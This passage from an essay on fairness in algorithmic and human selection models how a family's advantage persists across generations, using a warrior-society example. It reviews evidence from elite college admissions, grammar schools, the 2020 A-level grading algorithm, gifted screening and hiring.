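The third channel is the records of past winners, which developers use to train the algorithm. Suppose the warrior society trains its algorithm on records it kept under the hereditary rule, which cover only warriors' children, some of whom fought well and some badly. If strong children from warrior families show their strength in fencing, and strong children from other families show it in wrestling, the algorithm will learn to value fencing and give the wrestlers low scores. The army then rejects the wrestlers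 and never sees them fight, so next year's records again contain no successful wrestlers, and adding more records of this kind would not reveal the mistake.

Computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels, because the label (whether the person succeeded) exists only for those selected. The army could learn about the wrestlers by admitting a few at random. But Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that such exploration can raise ethical concerns, for example when a coin flip decides who gets bail.

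*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a preparatory course for a Brazilian national examination in which the selector learns only the results of the students it admits. A student's chance of passing the next examination rises after admission or a pass and falls with age. The underprivileged group became more qualified over time under every algorithm tried, with the largest gains under the paper's own method, SELLF. The choice of algorithm had limited influence, and the result depended mostly on the students' starting points and the simulation's rules for their progress. Seeing only admitted students' results therefore does not always keep a disadvantaged group behind.

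In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Mike Zajko (2020) argues more broadly that systems built to be objective end up reproducing the inequalities of the societies they learn from. He also thinks that blaming "biased data" can let developers treat those inequalities as somebody else's problem. The warrior society illustrates both points. Better records would close the records channel, which depends on error, but the other two channels would remain. A selector who never makes a mistake still gives training to the winners, and the winners still feed their children better.

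### The warriors' great-grandchildren

How long an advantage lasts depends on its size in each generation. *Persistence* measures that size as the chance that a child whose parent holds a place will win one, minus the chance for a child whose parent does not. It would be 1 under the old hereditary rule, when every warrior's child became a warrior and no one else did, and 0 if the society drew lots.

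In the running example, an accurate selector picks 60% of the warriors' children and 4.4% of the others, so persistence is 0.600 − 0.044 = 0.556. If each adult has one child and these chances stay the same in every generation, each contest produces 1,000 warriors out of 10,000 people. The warrior share stays at 10%, but some of the families they come from change.

A warrior's grandchild can win in two ways. Either the warrior's child won (60%) and the grandchild then wins as a warrior's child (60%), or the child lost (40%) and the grandchild wins anyway (4.4%). Altogether that makes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.044, or about 38%. The same step once more gives 25% for a great-grandchild. In general, a warrior's descendant after n generations wins with probability

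0.1 + 0.9 × (persistence)ⁿ

and a non-warrior's descendant with probability 0.1 − 0.1 × (persistence)ⁿ. The gap between the two is the persistence raised to the power n, which shrinks towards zero whenever persistence is below 1.

If the warriors hire better tutors and 95% of their children win places, the other 9,000 children compete for the remaining 50. Each of them then has about a 0.6% chance, and persistence rises to 0.944.

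| Chance of winning a place | Warrior's line, persistence 0.556 | Other line, persistence 0.556 | Warrior's line, persistence 0.944 | Other line, persistence 0.944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 60% | 4.4% | 95% | 0.6% |
| Grandchild | 38% | 6.9% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Great-grandchild | 25% | 8.3% | 86% | 1.6% |

Both societies hold open contests, and in both most winners are warriors' children. But with a persistence of 0.556, the gap between the two lines halves in a little over one generation, and three quarters of the warriors' great-grandchildren are not warriors. With a persistence of 0.944, the gap takes about twelve generations, or some 300 years, to halve. Societies with open contests can therefore be more or less caste-like. In the first, the families at the top change quite quickly, while the second differs from the old hereditary society mainly in theory.

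The milder society may still look closed to non-warriors, about 87% of whom would have no warrior among their next three generations of descendants. With 0.944, the figure is 98%. Even if warriors were chosen by lot, the figure would be 73% because there are so few places, so inheritance explains only part of the 87%.

The calculation assumes that only the parent's position affects a child's chances. In it, a child whose father just missed a place does no better than one whose family has never come close, even if the first child's grandfather was a warrior. If grandparents matter too, family advantages last longer. For example, if warriors' grandchildren whose own parents lost won 20% of the time instead of 4.4%, the overall chance for a warrior's grandchild would be 44% instead of 38%.

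It also assumes that the chances never change. If each generation of winners used its prizes to buy a bigger head start than the one before, persistence would climb from 0.556 towards 0.944 and beyond. If rich families had already bought everything that helps, persistence might fall as other families caught up.

### When a child's community matters too

Even if no single family stays on top, one group of families may stay ahead of another. Suppose the warrior society has two valleys of equal size, and 15% of the adults in one and 5% in the other are warriors. If a child's chances depend only on the parent's position, the ten-point gap shrinks to 5.6 points after one generation and 1.7 after three.

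But children may also learn from warrior neighbours. Suppose a child's chance of winning is 4/9 of the share of warriors in the valley, plus 5/9 if the parent is a warrior. In the valley with 15% warriors, warriors' children then win about 62% of the time and others 6.7%. In the valley with 5%, the figures are 58% and 2.2%. Each valley keeps the same share of warriors in the next generation, so the gap never closes. Yet the averages for the whole society, 61% for warriors' children and 4.3% for others, are almost the same as in the running example. Someone who compared only parents with their children could hardly tell whether the valleys were converging.

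The economist Glenn Loury (1977), in *A Dynamic Theory of Racial Income Differences*, argued this way against the belief that ending racial discrimination would eventually end racial inequality. In his model, innate ability is equally common in every race and class, and employers treat equally qualified workers alike. Becoming skilled costs less for young people who are abler or have richer parents, and they do it if the extra pay for skilled work covers the cost. The model also allows for what Loury called racialism, by which he meant, without moral judgement, that people group themselves socially by race. Black and white children from equivalent families therefore grow up in different communities, and a black child's cost of becoming skilled depends on the average income of black people as well as on the parents' income.

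Loury found that the gap between the races eventually disappears if there is no racialism and an extra dollar of parental income lowers a child's cost of becoming skilled by less than a dollar, and by less the richer the parents are. The less-than-a-dollar condition has much the same effect as a persistence below 1. He also found that if communities form along racial lines and influence their children, equal opportunity laws will not necessarily close the gap, even when family income makes no difference.

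In one version of the model, a society moves towards equality if its past discrimination was mild, but settles into permanent inequality if it begins below a certain ratio of black to white income. In another, any initial gap becomes permanent. Loury rejected the idea that people in a free society rise to the level of their competence, because "no one travels that road entirely alone".

Samuel Bowles, Loury and Rajiv Sethi took this further in *Group Inequality* (2014), which assumes that the more skilled people someone knows, the easier it is for them to learn a skill. They identified conditions under which group inequality persists even without differences in ability, discrimination by employers, or difficulty borrowing to pay for training. The groups must be segregated enough that people mostly know members of their own group. More mixing can make equality possible, but if the disadvantaged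 group is large, it can also make learning harder for everybody and leave the whole society less skilled. These results show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are, and they depend heavily on how much people learn from their acquaintances.

In the college model of Pokharel and colleagues, a gap between groups lasts only if the leading group has an extra advantage. Everyone who goes to college has the same chance p of being highly qualified afterwards, and there are places for a fraction α of the population. In their main example, p is 0.9 and α is 0.3. Without the extra advantage, both groups settle at 27% highly qualified, whatever their starting points. Their equations imply that about 86% of a small gap near that point survives each generation, so the gap closes slowly. A higher p makes it close more slowly still.

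The model then gives people in the leading group who do not go to college an extra probability ε of becoming or staying qualified. Any ε above zero makes the gap permanent. If unselected people are otherwise never qualified and ε is at least 2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α), which is 0.15 in the example, the trailing group ends up with no highly qualified members. The college meets equalised odds in every generation, so the model supports the argument's fifth premise as well as its fourth.

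In a more detailed simulation, ability varies continuously, with a standard deviation of 1 at the start. An average boost of only 0.06 to the leading group's unselected members gives that group about 60% of the places instead of half. Both versions are greatly simplified. For instance, nobody changes groups, and the leading group's advantage does not depend on the size of its lead.

### How today's choices change tomorrow's applicants

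These models hold the selection rule fixed and follow the groups. Other models are used to study how a different rule would change the people who apply next time. Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that lends according to credit scores. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default, while rejected applicants' scores stay the same. A bank can therefore harm the group that a fairness criterion is supposed to help if it meets the criterion by lending to people who will probably default.

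Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A borrower who repays with probability a can expect to gain 75a − 150(1 − a) points, which is positive only if a is above two thirds. If the bank had been lending only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, lowering the minimum to 70% for a disadvantaged group would help the new borrowers on average. Demographic parity might require lowering it to 50%. That would hurt the new borrowers on average if their chances were spread evenly between 50% and 80%, because a borrower with the average chance of 65% can expect to lose about 4 points. Similarly, a sword school that admitted children too weak to finish could leave them with injuries and a reputation for failure.

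Valdrighi and colleagues used the same kind of model to ask when a fairer rule is also better for the bank. At first, a fairer rule usually costs the bank some profit. But applicants just below the bar are nearly as profitable as those just above it, and some of them repay, improve their scores and come back as safer customers. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that the bank does better in the end by giving fairness at least some minimum weight if two conditions hold. First, the bank must pursue fairness by treating the worst-off group better, not by rejecting more people from the other group. Second, accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point must, on average, make that person less costly to the bank afterward than rejecting them would. They found the same pattern in American credit data on white and Black consumers.

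Better predictions do not show that a lending policy has helped anyone, because a bank's predictions can improve when some of its customers become worse off. If the bank aims to make as few wrong decisions as possible, including rejections of people who would have repaid, it can benefit even when new borrowers default. Their scores fall so low that the bank can easily decide whether to lend to them again.

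Enforcing a fairness criterion year after year can also have different effects from enforcing it once. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites earlier research in which repeatedly enforcing demographic parity or equality of opportunity led to stagnation and wider gaps, sometimes wider than if the selector had pursued only its own advantage. The paper proposes limiting the difference between the groups' average scores instead, and proves that simple policies that prioritize raising people's scores lose little of the selector's benefit in the long term.

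*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) makes a case for helping the disadvantaged even though the planner in its model has no interest in equality. Society offers a scarce opportunity, such as a college place, to a fraction α of each generation. Ability, a, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both the advantaged and disadvantaged classes. A disadvantaged person who gets the opportunity succeeds with probability σa, and an advantaged person with probability σa + τ, where τ is the benefit of a better start. A disadvantaged person who succeeds joins the advantaged class, and children usually inherit their parent's class. The planner wants as many successes as possible over all generations, but counts each generation's successes as worth γ times those of the one before, where γ is less than 1.

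If there were only one generation, the planner would apply the same standard to everyone. With many generations, a disadvantaged person's success is worth more than an advantaged person's, because it also gives that person's descendants a better start. The planner therefore prefers the disadvantaged applicant when two applicants are equally likely to succeed, and even when the disadvantaged one is slightly less likely to. Heidari and Kleinberg describe this as affirmative action that results from maximizing payoff alone.

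The preference can be temporary. Their formula for the point where it stops is

φ* = 1 − (ασ/2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2τγ/(1 − γ)))

where φ* is the disadvantaged share of the population, and the formula applies when the result lies between 0 and 1 − α. Take a society like the warriors', with 90% of people disadvantaged and places for 10%, and let σ be 0.6 and τ be 0.3. A planner who cared about one generation would set the bar at a 57% chance of success and give 55% of the places to the advantaged tenth. A planner who counts each generation half as much as the last (γ = 0.5) sets a lower bar for the disadvantaged until they are about 77% of the population. A more patient planner, with γ at 0.9, goes on until they are about 65%.

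After that, the planner sets the same high threshold for everyone, and no disadvantaged person meets it, because the advantaged class is now large enough to fill every place with people at least as likely to succeed as the best disadvantaged applicant. A planner who cares only about payoff may therefore help disadvantaged people for a while, then stop while some are still disadvantaged. With other parameter values, such as more places or a smaller τ, the help continues until hardly anyone is disadvantaged.

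Heidari and Kleinberg assume that the planner predicts success perfectly and that parents do not change their behaviour in response. As in the generational calculation, they also assume that only a family's present class matters, which they list as a limitation. Their result depends most on what the better start consists of. If it is food and schooling, enlarging the advantaged class makes more people capable. But if it is only being ahead of others, as when a private sword tutor teaches tricks for beating untutored opponents, giving it to everyone adds nothing, and the planner no longer has a reason to favour poorer applicants.

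### First advantages that came by luck

Winners usually differ from losers before they win, so their later success does not show that winning helped them. To isolate the effect of winning, researchers look for people who gained their first advantage almost by chance.

One such accident is where a child's birthday falls relative to the school entry date. If a school admits children once a year, the oldest in a class may be nearly a year older than the youngest, which is a fifth of a five-year-old's life. *The Persistence of Early Childhood Maturity* (Bedard and Dhuey, 2006) compared such children across several rich countries. The youngest scored 4 to 12 percentiles below the oldest in fourth grade and 2 to 9 below in eighth. In Canada and the United States, the youngest were also less likely to go to university. Birthdays therefore still affected children's results long after a few months'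 difference in age should have stopped mattering.

However, this gap shrank, when a compounding advantage should have made it grow. Todd Elder and Darren Lubotsky (2009), in *Kindergarten Entrance Age and Children's Achievement*, found that American children who started older had an advantage in the first months of kindergarten, which then declined sharply. They concluded that it came mostly from what the children had learned before school, not from a greater ability to learn once there. Sandra Black, Paul Devereux and Kjell Salvanes (2011) found that the age at which Norwegian children started school had little effect on how much education they eventually got. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that age matters more in youth sport, where coaches give more attention to the older children in an age group because they are bigger. They offer this as an illustration, without data, but it fits the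 fourth premise better than ordinary schooling does, because a team can drop its youngest children while a school keeps teaching them.

Research grants come closer to the warrior contest, because only applicants above a cut-off get anything. Reviewers' scores are too rough to distinguish reliably between proposals just above and just below it. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) therefore compares recent PhDs who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant from a large Dutch programme. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000.

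This is strong evidence that success can breed success, but training does not seem to explain it, since Bol and colleagues found no sign that the winners did better later because of what the first grant had enabled them to achieve. Winning a grant seems to have helped in itself, perhaps because later reviewers took it as a mark of quality. Part of the gap also arose because the losers applied for further grants less often. A perfect algorithm that judged only ability would remove the first effect by ignoring earlier grants, but it would not remove the second, because it could not select people who did not apply.

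Narrow losers can also recover. *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Those who missed were more likely to disappear from the agency's system permanently, but those who persevered outperformed the narrow winners. The researchers thought that the departure of weaker scientists explained only part of this. A single defeat can therefore leave a capable person better off, at least where there is another contest to enter, whereas Fishkin's warriors get only one chance, at sixteen.

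Unlike the studies above, research described in *A broader view of discrimination* follows an advantage beyond one lifetime. Felipe Valencia Caicedo studied the Jesuit missions among the Guaraní people of South America, where missionaries taught as well as preached from 1609 until political upheaval in Spain and Portugal ended the missions in 1767 and 1768. He argues that the locations of the missions were essentially random. Some 250 years later, places nearer a former mission have literacy rates 10 to 15% higher and incomes 10% higher than places further away.

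That is about nine generations. With a persistence of 0.556, roughly half of one percent of a family's original advantage would remain, and with 0.944 about 60% would. Either families near the missions kept their advantages extraordinarily well, or the advantage belonged partly to the places, through schools, trades and neighbours, as it would in a valley full of warriors. The comparison is between areas, so it cannot separate these explanations.

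## How closely real selection follows parental position

The persistence figures for the two warrior societies, 0.556 and 0.944, were invented, but researchers have measured how closely the results of real contests for good jobs and university places follow parents' position. Whether a result looks caste-like depends partly on what it is compared with. Any test of developed ability favours advantaged children more than a lottery would, but it may favour them less than a teacher's recommendation or an admissions officer's impression.

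### Incomes and surnames

Economists mostly compare incomes. A common method ranks all parents by income from 0 to 100, ranks their grown children the same way, and measures the average gap between children whose parents are ten ranks apart. The gap would be zero if parents' income made no difference, and ten if the children exactly repeated their parents' order. In Denmark it is about 2.6 ranks for the sons of Danish-born fathers and 2.4 for the daughters, according to *Intergenerational Mobility of Immigrants in 15 Destination Countries* (2025). Raj Chetty and other economists put the American figure at 3.4 in *Where Is the Land of Opportunity?* (2014). For Brazil, Britto, Fonseca and colleagues estimate 5.5 in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Land of Inequality*. They also find that 46% of children born into the poorest fifth of Brazilian families remain in the poorest fifth as adults,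 compared with the 20% expected if birth had no influence.

These three countries fit a wider pattern. *Intergenerational Income Mobility around the World*, by Muñoz Saavedra and Van der Weide, presents a database of estimates for 87 countries with 84% of the world's population, and finds less mobility where incomes are more unequal. The World Bank, which publishes the database, adds that mobility tends to be higher in richer countries. The database so far covers only fathers and sons.

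Persistence in the warrior society is the difference between the chance that children of the top tenth reach the top tenth and the chance that other children do, so the income figures need converting. A rough conversion assumes that parents' and children's standing jointly follow a bell curve. About 37% of the children of Brazil's richest tenth would then reach the richest tenth themselves, against 7% of other children, a persistence of about 0.3. For Danish sons the chances are about 20% and 9%, a persistence of about 0.1. The Brazilian figure is probably too low, since Britto and colleagues found a stronger link among the top 5%. Even so, it is not much more than half the figure for the milder warrior society, and Denmark is closer to a lottery than to either warrior society.

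One reason is that people can reach a high income in many ways, whereas the warrior society has a single contest. Particular professions look much more closed. Sam Friedman and Daniel Laurison report in *The Class Ceiling* (2019) that in Britain the children of doctors are 24 times as likely as other people to become doctors, compared with a ratio of 13.5 in the running example. But few people become doctors. If 0.5% of other children do, then 12% of doctors' children do, and persistence is only 0.115. An outsider who wants to be a doctor will care about the ratio, because it measures how unequal the chances are. Persistence measures how long the same families stay, and by that measure medicine is not a caste, because most doctors' children do something else.

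Measured incomes may understate what families pass on, because they vary for reasons that have little to do with family standing. A surgeon's daughter may earn little because she runs a charity. Danish fathers and sons resemble each other more closely in hourly wages than in annual earnings, which also depend on how much people work. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), the economic historian Gregory Clark tried to avoid this problem by tracking rare surnames that had once been common among an elite, such as the Swedish nobility or students at Oxford and Cambridge. He measured how quickly the average standing of people with those names fell back towards the population average, and concluded that 70 to 90% of a status gap survives each generation, in both modern Sweden and medieval England. At 75%, a gap halves in about two and a half generations, or about 60 years. That is much slower than in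 the milder warrior society and much faster than in the harsher one.

Critics reply that a surname's average standing reflects more than the family. Names also mark ethnic groups, regions and religions, and people who share these may raise or lower one another's standing. Kelly Vosters and Martin Nybom (2017) tested Clark's idea on individual families in Sweden and the United States by combining several measures of the parents' status. They found persistence little higher than earlier studies of income had. Both sides could be largely right, because individual families may rise and fall fairly quickly within groups that converge slowly or not at all. In the example of the two valleys, the gap between the valleys never closed, although persistence from parents to their own children was only about 0.56.

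None of these figures measures equality of opportunity directly. According to IZA World of Labor, a site where economists summarise research, their link to it is less clear-cut than people often assume. Children may resemble their parents partly because they share genes or like the same work, and a Rawlsian would object to neither. Finding out how much selection contributes requires looking at particular selectors.

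### The eleven-plus after Williams

England has abolished most of its grammar schools, but 163 remain, and in a few areas, such as Kent and Buckinghamshire, the eleven-plus entrance exam still decides which kind of state school many children attend. Jonathan Cribb, David Jesson and colleagues studied grammar school admissions in *Poor Grammar* (2013), a report for the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity. Fewer than 3% of entrants were entitled to free school meals, the usual marker of poverty in English school statistics. Almost 13% came from outside the state system, mostly from fee-paying schools.

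These figures would not surprise Williams, but they don't show whether the exam was accurate. To test that, the researchers compared children who had reached the same high level in national tests of English and mathematics at the end of primary school. In areas with selective schools, 66% of the high scorers who were not entitled to free school meals went to a grammar school, compared with 40% of those who were. Poverty therefore reduced children's chances of a place beyond the effect it had already had on their test results. Some poorer parents may not have entered their children for the exam, and others could not pay for coaching in its particular types of question. Many grammar schools have since given some priority to poorer applicants, so the gap may be different now.

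### The most selective American colleges

The best-documented case is the twelve American colleges known as Ivy-Plus, which are the eight Ivy League colleges, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) linked anonymised application records to parents' tax returns and to scores on the SAT and ACT, the two standard admission tests.

Test scores already differ by parental income. The Harvard Gazette (2023) reported from this research that children of the richest 1% were 13 times likelier than children of low-income families to score 1300 or more out of 1600. Four fifths of children in the poorest tenth of families never sit a test, and the gap is wider when non-takers are counted. Chetty and colleagues' figures then imply that about 28% of children of the richest 1% score at least 1300, against 0.5% of children of the poorest fifth.

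The same figures allow a comparison with the warrior contest. The middle column below gives an estimate of who would attend if colleges kept their present mix of scores but gave children with similar scores the same chance of a place.

| Share of Ivy-Plus students | Actual | If only test scores mattered | If places followed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% of families | 16% | 7% | 1% |
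| Richest tenth | 55% | 45% | 10% |
| Poorer half | 11% | 10% | 50% |

The richest tenth of families supply 55% of the students, close to the 60% of places that the warriors' tenth wins in the running example. Their share of students is 45 percentage points above their share of the population. About 35 of those points come from their children's test scores, and the other 10 come from their children doing better than others with similar scores.

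The bottom row is a bigger problem for reformers who blame the colleges, because selection on scores alone would leave the poorer half of families with about a tenth of the places, much as they have now. The places the very rich would lose would go mainly to families between the 60th and 90th percentiles of income, whose share would rise from about 29% to 39%. The third premise therefore holds here in a strong form, since a selector that looked only at performance would still draw students largely from the top tenth of families by income.

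This assumes that the scores accurately measure students' potential. Chetty and colleagues note that rich students may score above their potential because they prepare more and retake the test more often. If so, part of the 35 points is measurement error, which a better test would remove.

Chetty and colleagues broke down the advantage that children from the richest 1% have in attending Ivy-Plus colleges after accounting for test scores. An average class of 1,650 has 261 students from these families. It would have 93 if they attended at the same rate as middle-class children with the same scores. (Comparing them with all children with similar scores gives about 120, because middle-class children are the least likely to attend at a given score.) Of the 168 extra students, 34 are there because rich children apply more often and 20 because they accept offers more often. Athletic recruitment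 accounts for 27, preferences for the children of alumni (legacies) for 52, and higher ratings for non-academic qualities such as leadership and extracurricular activities for 35. The split depends somewhat on the order in which the causes are removed, but admissions decisions account for most of the extra students in any order.

These preferences would be defensible if they picked out merit that tests overlook. Chetty and colleagues found that legacy applicants were about four times as likely as others with comparable scores to get into the college their parents had attended, but only slightly more likely to get into other Ivy-Plus colleges, so they can't have been much stronger candidates. Applicants from non-religious private schools were twice as likely to get in as applicants with the same scores and parental income from public schools in affluent neighbourhoods. The private-school applicants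 had no higher academic ratings but much higher non-academic ratings, perhaps partly because their teachers and counsellors wrote stronger letters.

After adjusting for the benefit of attending a better college, Chetty and colleagues found that legacies, athletes and applicants with high non-academic ratings were no more likely than comparable applicants to reach top incomes, elite graduate schools or prestigious firms, and were sometimes less likely. Test scores did predict success. Among Ivy-Plus students, those who scored 1600 on the SAT were about 16 percentage points more likely to work at a prestigious firm at 25 than those who scored 1400. The admissions preferences therefore help the children of the present elite but do little to identify who will do well in later careers.

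By contrast, the highly selective public universities in the study admitted rich and poor applicants with the same scores at nearly identical rates. Rich students were still overrepresented, partly because they scored higher and partly because they applied more often, especially to out-of-state universities.

### What a place is worth

The fourth premise is that winning brings further opportunities, and these colleges provide good evidence for it. Since the colleges pick students who would do well anywhere, Chetty and colleagues compared applicants who were admitted from the waiting list with those who were not. If a college had admitted the more able applicants from its waiting list, other Ivy-Plus colleges should have favoured the same people. They did not, which suggests that the choice depended on chance factors such as whether the orchestra needed a player.

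According to the published version of *Diversifying Society's Leaders* (2026), attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average leading public university raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. It nearly doubles the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of working at a prestigious firm. The effect on average earnings is much smaller. Missing an Ivy-Plus place therefore costs most students little money, but these places matter a great deal for entry to the small group at the top, whose children are the most likely to win them.

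### Tests against human judgement

Most selective American colleges stopped requiring the SAT or ACT during the pandemic, and many people hoped this would help poorer applicants. The most prestigious ones have since reinstated the requirement. Dartmouth was the first in the Ivy League to do so, and Georgetown University reported its argument that scores help staff notice promising students from less-resourced backgrounds who "might otherwise be missed". The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard announces return to required testing* (2024) likewise said that testing expands opportunity. In June 2026 Columbia became the last Ivy League university to bring the requirement back, for students applying in 2027–28 (Leton, 2026, *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*, Columbia Spectator). Most American colleges have not followed. The Washington Examiner cites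 a count by the campaign group FairTest of more than 2,085 universities that still make tests optional or ignore them.

Dartmouth's argument makes some sense because, when tests are optional, applicants tend to send only scores that look good beside those of other admitted students. At Columbia, the median score rose from 1505 in 2019 to 1540 among the 61% of admitted students who submitted one in 2023. A student who scored 1400, far above anyone else at her struggling school, might withhold her score, and the admissions office would not learn how unusual she was.

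The Harvard Crimson (2025) reported that 21% of Harvard's first-year students, the first class admitted under the restored testing requirement, were eligible for Pell grants, the federal awards for low-income students, roughly the same share as the year before. Julie Park, an education professor who advised Harvard in the lawsuit over its use of race in admissions, doubted that the requirement would bring in more low-income students. Dropping tests also seems to have had little effect. Top Tier Admissions, an admissions consultancy, quotes a Cornell task force's conclusion that the change in testing policy had not "played a major role" in diversifying Cornell's students by family income. One Harvard class is weak evidence, but both results are consistent with the table above, in which the poorer half's share hardly changes when scores become decisive.

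Tests have made a much bigger difference where the alternative was a recommendation. In a large Florida school district, children used to enter gifted classes only if a parent or teacher referred them for an IQ test. From 2005 the district gave every second-grader a short non-verbal test and referred high scorers for the IQ test. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, compared third-graders in the two years before the change with those in the two years after. The share in the gifted programme rose from 1.4% to 4.3% among children who were poor or still learning English, and from 5.1% to 6.6% among the rest.

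The standards had not changed, so the newly identified children must have been overlooked before. Their IQs were close to those of the disadvantaged children whom parents and teachers had already been identifying, but their state test scores were lower. Card and Giuliano suggest that adults often fail to recognise ability in poor and immigrant children whose schoolwork is unremarkable. When the district ran short of money and suspended the screening in 2010, the overall share of children identified as gifted fell back to its old level within a year. The economist Susan Dynarski, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, writes that the racial and ethnic disparities also returned and were as large as before.

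This is the strongest evidence against the view that accurate selection makes matters worse. The third premise compares a perfect selector with one whose mistakes favour nobody, but Florida's parents and teachers made mistakes that favoured children who were already ahead. A more accurate procedure therefore passed on less advantage than the one it replaced.

But the gap narrowed from 3.7 percentage points to 2.3 only with the help of a lower IQ threshold for disadvantaged children, who needed 116 rather than 130. Card and Giuliano report that about a quarter of the disadvantaged children identified under the old system, and a fifth of those newly identified, had IQs of at least 130. If the threshold had been 130 for everyone, screening all children would therefore have more than doubled the share of disadvantaged children admitted to the programme, from roughly 0.35% to 0.9%, but the share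 of other children admitted would have stayed at around 6%. Card and Giuliano caution that they studied only one district.

### An algorithm that graded the school

England's A-level grading in 2020 shows how an algorithm can do worse than an exam. A-levels, the exams on which English universities base their offers, were cancelled because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, its algorithm mostly ignored the predictions. It set each school's spread of grades from its results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted this for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

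Under Ofqual's algorithm, a brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade would have struggled to get one. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' predictions, which were usually more generous, and private schools have more small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. Ofqual lowered nearly two fifths of teachers' predictions. After a few days of protest, the government dropped the algorithm and gave pupils their teachers' grades where these were higher.

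Ofqual had reason to adjust teachers' predictions, which would have raised the share of grades at A or above from about a quarter to well over a third. Its algorithm may have been fairly accurate for schools as a whole, but it treated individuals badly because it judged them largely on other pupils' results. In the warrior society, this would be like giving each village as many warrior places as it had won in the past and letting its strongest children take them, so a village that had never produced a warrior would get no places.

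### Employers

Employers have more freedom than exam boards, and some use it to favour applicants who seem upper-class. For *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty* (2016), the sociologists Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik sent invented applications from law students to 316 offices of leading American law firms. The students had the same grades and work experience, but some had upper-class hobbies such as sailing and polo, and others had cheaper ones. The upper-class man got interview invitations from about 16% of the offices he applied to, and the lower-class man from about 1%. Upper-class signals did not help women, and some lawyers suspected upper-class women of being less committed to the job.

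Software that ignores hobbies such as sailing might still favour the same families through their colleges. Jain and colleagues describe selection as a chain in which each decision affects the next. Access to many jobs depends on college admission, which depends on test scores and access to extracurricular activities. Some employers have also used credit scores to choose staff because these scores correlate with job performance, and a young person's credit presumably depends a good deal on whether their parents could help with money.

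Hayate Iso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, tested language models on matching résumés to job descriptions. Recent models showed less gender and racial bias than earlier ones, but significant bias over educational background remained. The study did not cover the applicants' parents, so it cannot show how far the models favour rich families. A model that prefers graduates of Ivy-Plus colleges could favour them, because more than half of those graduates come from the richest tenth of families. Software that looks for people who resemble a firm's current staff could do the same if the staff came from those colleges. To measure the effect, an employer would have to link its applicants to their parents' incomes, as Chetty and colleagues did for colleges.

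### Passing an advantage on and adding to it

Some selectors only pass on differences that existed when people applied, while others add to them. To distinguish the two, one can compare what each group received with what it would have received if only performance had counted. The public universities in Chetty and colleagues' study mostly pass advantage on, since rich and poor applicants with the same scores are equally likely to get in. The Ivy-Plus colleges add to it, as did the Florida referral system, and the English grammar schools added to the disadvantage of high-scoring poor children.

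Simons and Frankel (2022) argue in *A More Equal Future* that there may often be no way to build a predictive tool that avoids compounding inequality, so an organisation has to choose between deliberately reducing inequality and accepting that its system will entrench it. They imagine a social network that shows people the job advertisements they are most likely to click on. If women have clicked more on advertisements for lower-paid work, the system will keep showing them such work, even though nobody intended this.

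Simons and Frankel's claim is too strong for a single decision, because a university can select applicants without widening the gap between them. The claim is more plausible over a lifetime, because the education the university then gives its students widens the gap.

The distinction still matters for deciding who should act. Chetty and colleagues estimate that if Ivy-Plus colleges ended the three admission advantages of the rich, a typical class would gain 145 students from families below the 95th percentile of income, and its graduates would do no worse later. The colleges could make this change by themselves, but measuring applicants more carefully would not remove the gap in scores, which, as Chetty and colleagues point out, opens long before anyone applies.

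## Correcting the selection for unequal preparation

If Ivy-Plus colleges admitted students on test scores alone, about 45% of their students would still come from the richest tenth of families. To lower that share further, a college would have to admit some applicants who had a harder start over others who scored higher. The college did not cause the harder start, so anyone who supports this policy has to explain why a selector should make up for it.

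### Whether the selector owes anything

One explanation is that an injustice affects how everyone should treat its victim, including people who had no part in it. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that we have a reason not to compound earlier injustices. On her account, people compound an injustice when they make its harm worse and do so because of the injustice itself or its immediate effects. For example, a life insurer might charge a woman more because her partner beats her. The price is accurate, since battered women are more likely to die in the coming year, but it adds a financial cost to the harm of the abuse.

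Hellman's hiring example is closer to the warrior contest. Aliyah went to a poor school because the state distributed money unjustly, and an employer rejects her because she lacks the skills for the job. The employer has nothing against people from poor schools. But it chose its own criteria in a society with unjust schooling, and Hellman thinks it bears some responsibility for compounding the injustice, though less than the state does. In the same way, a judge who rejects a hungry child for being weak compounds the injustice of the hunger, so the child has a complaint even if the judge measured his strength perfectly.

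A selector cannot easily avoid the complaint by using different facts. Hellman imagines a lender who stops relying on income, because employers have discriminated against Black applicants, and uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment. If these are credit history, health and marital status, discrimination has probably harmed Black applicants in those respects too.

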